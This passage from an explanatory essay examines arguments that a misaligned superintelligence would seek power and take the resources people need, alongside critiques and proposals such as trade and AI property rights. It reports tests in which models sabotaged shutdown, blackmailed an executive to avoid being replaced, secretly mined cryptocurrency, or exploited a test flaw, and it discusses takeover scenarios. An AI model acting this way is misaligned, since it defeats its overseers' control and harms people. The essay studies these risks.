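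Defenders of the argument can also reply that an AI that wants to be sure of having 60 units of land may take more as insurance. If it might lose 30% of its land, it needs about 86 units to be safe, which leaves 14 for food. The If Anyone Builds It supplement argues more generally that a superintelligence would prefer plans with a higher chance of success.

The supplement also describes an AI with between a hundred and ten million strange preferences. If even one of them is open-ended, the AI can use whatever resources the others leave. In the example, it would take 60 units for its main goal and the remaining 40 for a minor one, however weak that preference was. So every goal, not just the main one, would need a stopping point, or something else would have to limit what the AI takes.

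*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a broader conclusion about fixed objectives that score outcomes instead of actions. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that maximizes such an objective tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The danger comes from the AI's competence. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might change the world drastically, whereas a robot with random settings would only fall over. In the paper's model, limiting the AI's abilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

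The argument depends a good deal on its definition of catastrophe. It concerns cases where an AI that maximizes an unrelated objective leaves people with almost nothing of value, while an AI that acts at random leaves the world roughly as good as before. Someone who thinks the AI would stop early, or would seldom need what people need, will question that premise rather than the proof.

### What the theorems about power prove

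In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) took a different approach to the second premise. They studied simple worlds, called Markov decision processes, with a finite number of states. An agent moves from state to state and collects a reward that depends on where it is. An optimal policy is a plan that collects the most reward.

They define power as the average ability to achieve goals:

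power of state s = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward at state s, and V(s) is the total reward from the best plan that starts there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where it can choose the better of two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

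Turner and colleagues' proof works by shuffling rewards among states. In one of their small worlds, the agent can end up staying in any of four places, one of which represents being shut down. Whatever the four rewards are, the highest one lands on shutdown in only a quarter of the shuffles. They proved that avoiding shutdown gives the highest long-run average reward for at least half of the shuffled reward functions, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised that guarantee to three-quarters. The share could be far higher in a world with many more places to go. The later paper suggests that dying at once would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps one reward function in a million.

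This is a proven result about keeping options open, but it does not establish the second premise. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power tends to disempower others. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, while real systems learn imperfect policies and see only part of their surroundings. Alexander Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), addresses one of these limits by extending the theory to learned policies.

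Even in the simple worlds, the most powerful move isn't always the best one, because more options don't help an agent if it can only get what it wants by making a different move. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

### Would an AI pursue what would be useful to it?

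In his definition, Bostrom infers that an agent would probably pursue what would help it achieve its goals. Gallow objects that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and acquire resources, because that would delay the milk.

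One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about its desires. He is right about costs in general, but the reply may still hold for the AI in the argument. If that AI has a long-lasting, open-ended goal, building power stations could advance the goal many times more than the time spent building them delays it.

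Gallow also tested the thesis with decision theory. He supposed that an AI's desires were drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked whether some kinds of choice would still be more likely than others. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's desires and allow more choices later, but none towards acquiring resources.

A simple example shows the last of the three biases, towards acts that leave more choices open. Suppose one act leads directly to a single outcome, while another leads to a later choice among three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, the second act is better three times out of four. But the single outcome could be a gold mine and the other three could be hats, so a bias towards choices isn't the same as a bias towards wealth. Resources often bring more choices, and Gallow accepts that the two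 biases may overlap in particular decisions. In a reply to commenters, he added that plans for gaining power also tend to leave more to chance, which biases the AI against them, and that he doesn't know which bias would be stronger.

Nobody expects an AI's desires to be random, so the random model could be wrong in either direction. It exaggerates the danger if training gives AIs modest goals that people can satisfy, and understates it if training gives them open-ended ones. Turner and colleagues concede a similar point about their own theorems, since designers usually try to specify good rewards rather than choosing them at random.

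Other critics question the concepts behind the thesis. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the dangerous version. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is correct, goal preservation, which Gallow had partly confirmed, doesn't belong on Bostrom's list, but the argument about resource acquisition is unaffected.

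*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may predict little, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a seat in parliament or a billion dollars gives an agent more power depends on what the agent is trying to do. The claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. The fifth premise describes this situation, so the argument may be stronger for an AI that nobody can stop than for the systems that would come before it.

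### From some power to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Only the third leads to catastrophe. To illustrate the difference, he notes that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

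A defender of the argument can reply that, under the fourth premise, the AI lacks Thorstad's scruples. Somebody with no concern for others and no fear of the police might well rob the bank. Thorstad answers that a slight mistake in an AI's values wouldn't be enough. An AI that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned in a sense, but it wouldn't sacrifice humanity for tea. The argument works only if the AI badly undervalues people, or values something else so much that people's interests hardly count by comparison.

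He also doubts that the theorems on shutdown identify a lasting threat. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep and from which it can never return. By the same shuffling argument, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland, which would solve the problem. If this fix seems too easy because a sensible AI wouldn't much care which sheep it counts, then the number of states was never a good guide to what an AI would do. This is a strong objection to drawing predictions from the theorems alone, but it has less force against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose result doesn't depend on counting states.

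Thorstad thinks that modern language models are unlikely to misread instructions as badly as Russell's cancer-curing machine, because they learn a great deal about human morality from text. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that such models understand the objection, but a conversation can't establish whether they act on it while pursuing a task.

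### What current systems do

Many early examples of AIs gaming their objectives were harmless. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible in well-wooded settings, then caused deforestation in new settings. These were simple agents in artificial worlds, and Marklund and colleagues likewise call most known cases benign.

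Newer experiments test language models that can use a computer. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and co-authors gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could finish, and in some versions of the test they did so in up to 97% of runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that unclear instructions explained much of this behaviour, because it disappeared in the models they tested once the instructions gave shutdown priority over the task. Either way, the models were protecting their ability to complete a task, as Omohundro predicted, but they weren't gathering resources.

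Harm to other people has also appeared in tests. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and co-authors, working with the AI company Anthropic, placed 16 models in simulated companies where they could read and send email. When the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, the model often tried to blackmail him. Some models did so in as many as 96% of runs. Several wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway, which weakens the reassurance in GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few alternatives, so the percentages don't indicate how often models would attempt blackmail in ordinary work. The blackmail took almost no resources beyond a few emails.

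Harm outside a simulation could require just as few resources. If an agent broke into another company's computers to find out how a test was scored, the harm would come from the intrusion, not from heavy resource use.

A case closer to the second premise comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), in which engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent in training had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for either, and its tasks didn't require them. The agent took a resource, but the mining had no clear connection to any goal, so it is uncertain whether this was instrumental convergence or a habit learned by trial and error. The company training the agent bore the loss, in computing time and money.

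## Would a far more powerful AI leave humans what they need?

An AI that did not care about people and kept expanding would probably destroy the conditions they live in, even if it had no use for their food. An AI that cared about them slightly might well spare them, because in the long run doing so would use very little of its resources. The effect of humans on wildlife is weak evidence about either case, because machines differ from people in what they consume, what they depend on and how far they could grow.

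### What machines would need

People and wild animals live on the same plants, but machines need electricity, metals, space and cooling. They can get much of this where few plants grow, so their overlap with other beings in the harm formula could be far lower than it has been for humans.

As a rough calculation, suppose solar farms in a sunny desert deliver 20 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night and over the gaps between panels. Producing 70 terawatts, about the energy in the land's potential plant growth, would take 3.5 million square kilometres. That is less than half the Sahara and under 3% of the world's ice-free land. Humans appropriated a quarter of potential plant growth to get 17 terawatts. Per unit of energy, machines would take nearly 40 times less plant growth than humans did, even if the solar farms stood on land of average fertility.

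At present the overlap is larger than this. Companies build data centres near power grids, cables and customers, so the machines compete with households for electricity and sometimes for drinking water. The overlap would also rise again if a machine economy that started in the desert kept doubling, because it would soon spread to farmland. Covering all ice-free land with panels at the same yield would produce about 2,600 terawatts, which is only about five doublings from 70 terawatts.

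In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a future in which most people eventually starve, though nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and in region after region, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food. Pollution that is poisonous to people but harmless to machines also rises in some places. The story is meant to show how this could happen, but it doesn't explain why people who still owned farms couldn't eat their own crops. Starvation on that scale would require most people to have neither land nor money, or nobody to enforce their claim to what they own.

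### What machines could do without

Humans can't take everything, because they need crops, pollinating insects, working soils and a tolerable climate. A machine economy that could build and repair itself would not need living soil, and oxygen and moisture would mainly corrode its machines.

For now, AI systems need people to make chips, mend cables and run power stations, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. This protects people even if AI has no goodwill towards them, but only until robots can do the same work.

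Other differences favour people. Developers train AI systems and can try to make them care about people, whereas no wild animal designed the human brain or chose what humans learned as children. People can also see a threat coming, bargain and fight. But their ability to fight may give an AI a reason to remove them as well as a reason to bargain with them.

### How far the growth could go

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and AI accounted for only part of it. The table shows how many times that power would have to double to equal some larger energy flows, but it is not a forecast.

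| Flow of energy | Terawatts | Doublings from data centres' use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Food energy used by 8 billion people | 0.8 | 4 |
| World energy use | about 20 | 8–9 |
| Potential plant growth on land | about 70 | 10 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | about 174,000 | 22 |
| The Sun's total output | about 380 trillion | 53 |

Data centres therefore use less than 0.1% of the energy in the land's potential plant growth. If their use grew by 15% a year, it would double about every five years, and ten doublings would take half a century. If machines built their own factories and doubled their power supply every year, ten doublings would take a decade. Nobody knows whether either rate could last that long, but physics doesn't limit capture to the quarter that humans reached. If the species–energy formula is right, most of the damage would come as capture approached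 100%, a level of which humans have no experience.

Waste heat does limit growth on the Earth's surface, because nearly all the energy that machines use turns into heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. If power stations add heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra as well. By standard estimates of how the climate responds to added heat, an extra 1%, or about 1,200 terawatts, would warm the surface by roughly 2°C. That is about 60 times the world's present energy use, but data centres would reach it after only about 14 doublings of their 2025 power use. After about three more doublings, the extra heat would reach 10%. The same rule would then give nearly 20°C of warming, though that is far outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

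This applies fully to fission and fusion power and to energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, though panels are darker than sand and so absorb more than a desert would. Machines in space could radiate their heat without warming the Earth.

Waste heat would restrain an AI only to the extent that it interfered with the AI's own operations. Chips run at temperatures that would kill a person, though cooling them becomes harder as the surroundings warm. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI might boil off the oceans as coolant. Boiling them away would take roughly as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in nearly 700 years, so it would require an economy much larger than the planet's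 sunlight could power. People would die of the heat long before the oceans were gone, so the harm would come from waste rather than competition for food.

### The price of sparing people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) gives several reasons why an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. The AI could burn living things for energy. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. People might also build a rival superintelligence.

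On the first point, he recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. The figure is about right for land. Plants contain roughly 450 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 130 megajoules per square metre of ice-free land, which equals eight days of average sunshine. But plants can be burned only once, and all of them together contain as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 27 hours. Soares would answer that an indifferent AI will use the plants as well as the Sun if they yield more energy than collecting them uses.

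In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that somebody should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's eventual resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought keeping the Earth habitable would set the AI back mainly by delaying it, and by closer to a month than a year. His range is plausible for an AI that wants to settle distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach over billions of years, so a year's delay would lose about one part in several billion of what the AI could reach, and a month's delay would lose a twelfth of that.

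Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, and he thought the by-products of rapid industrial growth were a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. He thought the most likely cause of such deaths was conflict between AIs, because a few days' lead hardly matters to a civilization but can win one competitor a much larger share. Weak AIs might also kill people to take power, or an AI might want something that rules out human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

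Soares replied that his essay concerned only an AI that didn't care about people at all, and Christiano accepted that such an AI might kill them. They still disagree about how likely total indifference is and how much of a threat people would pose. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced machine civilization could guard against humans using less than a trillionth of its resources, whereas Soares thinks killing them would be simpler than watching them. Soares also expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, which would leave little time for the conflicts that worry Christiano most.

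How much an AI would give up by sparing people depends heavily on what it leaves them and how large it has already grown. The table compares three possibilities, assuming 13 million square kilometres of cropland and average sunshine.

| What the AI leaves to people | Terawatts | Share of the sunlight reaching Earth | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare food energy, 100 watts each | 0.8 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 480 trillion |
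| The sunlight on today's cropland | about 2,400 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 160 billion |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | about 174,000 | all of it | 1 in 2.2 billion |

An AI that commands the Sun's whole output could leave people the entire Earth and give up only a tiny share of its energy. An AI confined to the Earth's surface would give up more than 1% of the available sunlight by leaving people their farmland, and all of it by leaving them the whole planet. A patient AI could accept that early loss, knowing that it would soon be trivial, but an AI in a race with others might not.

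### Why cheap doesn't mean safe

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues against the idea that people are safe because the solar system has plenty of room. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He points out that the same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

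Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the share in question. This is true, but it doesn't support the idea Yudkowsky was attacking. Arnault gives to causes he chooses, and his wealth doesn't explain why he chooses them. The essay shows that the smallness of a request is not a reason to grant it, but leaves open whether an AI would have a reason.

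Sparing the Earth would also take some engineering, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so a gap in a swarm of them would not stay lined up with the planet by itself. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which could overheat the Earth unless the AI directed it elsewhere. An AI could probably solve both problems, but would do so only if it wanted to.

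The argument also depends on the AI wanting all the sunlight instead of a modest amount. Yudkowsky's simplest reason to expect this is that a company would count an AI that settled for one solar panel in the woods as a failure and build another. He cites o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was given a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the target itself and obtained the answer. This is good evidence that companies select for persistence, but weaker evidence that an AI would want ever more resources, because o1 was still finishing the task it had been given. Commercial pressure also works against such an AI, since customers have little use for one that takes their sunlight.

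### What slight concern would buy

Slight concern from a powerful AI could achieve more for people than people's slight concern achieves for wildlife. People and wild animals share one planet, so protecting the animals properly would cost several times the 0.15% of world GDP that people spend on it. If an AI with access to the whole solar system devoted the same share of its resources to people, it would be using over a million times the higher of Christiano's two figures.

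The most detailed analysis of the consequences is Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which is described in its own text as speculative and low-effort. It assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, and estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of their eventual resources. It puts the chance that the AIs would have at least slight concern for people at about 85%, and the chance that slight concern wouldn't be enough at about 20%. This gives an almost 70% chance that slight concern exists and saves most people from the effects of industrial growth. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, the notes estimate that about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

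These numbers are guesses, and the 85% chance of slight concern matters most. A reader who commented on the Redwood Research notes put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. He argued that instilling real concern for people that survives in a superintelligence would take so much successful training that a takeover would be unlikely in the first place. Replacing 85% with his figure lowers the chance that slight concern saves people from almost 70% to between 8% and 12%.

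An AI's slight concern for humans may come from its training or from outside incentives. Some writers suggest that an AI might keep people alive because it expects to meet aliens who would pay for them, or because it thinks civilizations elsewhere would reward such behaviour. Soares finds this reasoning confused. Even if it is sound, it gives people living now little to rely on, since nobody can check whether such aliens exist or what they would pay for.

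The notes list three ways an AI could care slightly about humans and still not leave them what they need. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a serious loss. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that any one that paused would fall behind. Or the AI might never act on its concern, just as people and organizations rarely act on very minor wishes that would take very little to fulfil but are unrelated to their other work.

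The outcome also depends on what the AI cares about. It could keep people in a shelter while it ruined the rest of the planet, or scan their brains and run them as software, which would take perhaps a trillionth of its resources. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI willing to pay a dollar for your survival would save you while air and food are freely available, but not once its industry has used up the planet and someone has to manufacture them.

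The AI also need not like people as they are. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that an AI could have many slightly human-like preferences without giving humanity a slightly nice future. People were fond of wolves, for example, but changed them greatly by breeding them into pugs. Soares likewise expects that an AI with some interest in something like humans would alter them to its taste, and he counts that as killing them. So an AI is more likely to care slightly about something human than to let people go on living their own lives.

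### Can people pay their way?

An AI that won't spare people for their own sake might still spare them because they are useful. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that ants are left out of the human economy because nobody can explain a job to them or make a deal with them, not because they are weak. Ants could clean narrow pipes or carry things into places that people can't reach, and people would gladly give them sugar in return. People can already talk to AI systems, so the comparison with ants doesn't show that trade would fail.

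Economists have a stronger reason to expect trade, called comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in what they are relatively good at. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example measured in energy. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. If the person makes one video and swaps it with the AI for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

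But the AI could instead take the person's 10,000 joules and make 500 videos with them. That would gain it a thousand times the 10 joules it saves by trading. Yudkowsky has this in mind when he writes that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people can produce more with their sunlight than a superintelligence could. The theory compares trading with not trading, and leaves out taking the other party's resources.

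Matthew Barnett replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that theft takes resources too. People fight hard against being killed, and an attacker must also overcome the laws and norms that protect them. In the example, theft stops being worthwhile if it uses more than 9,990 joules for every 10,000 taken. It might well use that much for an AI about as strong as a human army. As the AI's advantage grows, theft takes fewer resources, and what people have to sell probably becomes less valuable too.

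Even without theft, trade may not earn people enough to live on. As charlesd353 writes in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, "Comparative advantage alone doesn't mean you get to eat". A person needs about 9 megajoules of food a day. If a machine can do the same day's work with 1 megajoule, including the energy used to build it, and anyone can have more machines made, no employer will pay the person more than the equivalent of 1 megajoule. People could still find work, but a day's wage would buy only about a ninth of a day's food.

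This is roughly what happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans will fare better, because they are not perfect substitutes for AIs, can find new ways to work alongside them, and own the wealth that automation will create. The last reason, which did not apply to horses, is the strongest, but it has nothing to do with the value of labour.

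*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes an economic optimist who accepts that AI could bid up the price of energy until many people couldn't afford fuel or food, but expects governments to prevent this with taxes or limits on AI's energy use. The essay points out that the optimist is then relying on politics rather than comparative advantage. Whether people get what they need would depend on whether they still controlled governments, or at least kept their property.

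### Would AIs respect human property?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that under present law, people and AIs are heading for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The payoffs below illustrate this, with the human payoff first.

| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
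| Humans hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people hold back, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for people, so both sides attack and end up with 1 instead of 3. Peace is better for both because war uses up some resources and destroys others. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib suggests that people could in theory leave misaligned AIs to collect resources elsewhere, for example by giving them Jupiter.

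Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring claims in court, as companies can. Suppose that trade then adds 3 to each side's payoff when both hold back. Peace is now worth 6 to each side, more than the 5 from a surprise attack, so neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual attack is still stable too, so peace also requires each side to trust the other.

With the same numbers, attacking would again bring the AI more than peace if it grew so strong that a surprise attack would bring it 10, or if human work became worth so little that trade added only 1. The proposal therefore looks most promising for AIs of roughly human strength. Peace with a far more powerful AI has to depend on something other than the gains from trade.

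Guive Assadi proposes that AIs' need for secure property among themselves could lead them to leave humans what they need. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that if AIs hold property under the same laws as people, each has reason to fear that seizing human property would set a precedent, since any other owner might be next. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that his proposal makes sense only for AIs whose desires persist from one context to another, so he doesn't propose it for today's chatbots.

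*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently often ignored that of people from other cultures. The second example is more serious, because dodos had no contracts. European empires constantly fought one another and still took land from peoples who couldn't stop them. Slaveholding societies carefully protected their citizens' property. A group of owners can evidently agree on whose property counts, and the line between humans and machines would be easy to see.

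Owners who can't defend their property sometimes keep it. The young seldom vote to confiscate pensioners' savings, even though pensioners couldn't protect those savings by force. But the young have parents and expect to grow old, whereas no AI expects to become human. Assadi's argument would be stronger if human and machine property were so entangled, through shared companies and loans, that nobody could seize one without wrecking the other.

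Peace between unequal parties also exists without law. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young alone, apparently because they catch more rodents there and would be driven off if they attacked. People do not try to wipe out jellyfish, since swimming somewhere else is easier. Such examples are common, and they show that a stronger party often has better options than fighting. They are less reassuring about a stronger party that is expanding, because the animals that can be cited today are the ones that survived. Many of those that disappeared had no conflict with people except that they lived where someone wanted to plough.

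In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests combining payment and enforceable contracts with training AIs to be very averse to risk. Such an AI would prefer a modest, certain income to a gamble on seizing everything, even at good odds. An AI powerful enough to be sure of winning wouldn't be gambling, so risk aversion protects people only while the outcome of a takeover is in doubt. During that period, it has an advantage over the other proposals because it could work even on an AI that didn't care about people at all.
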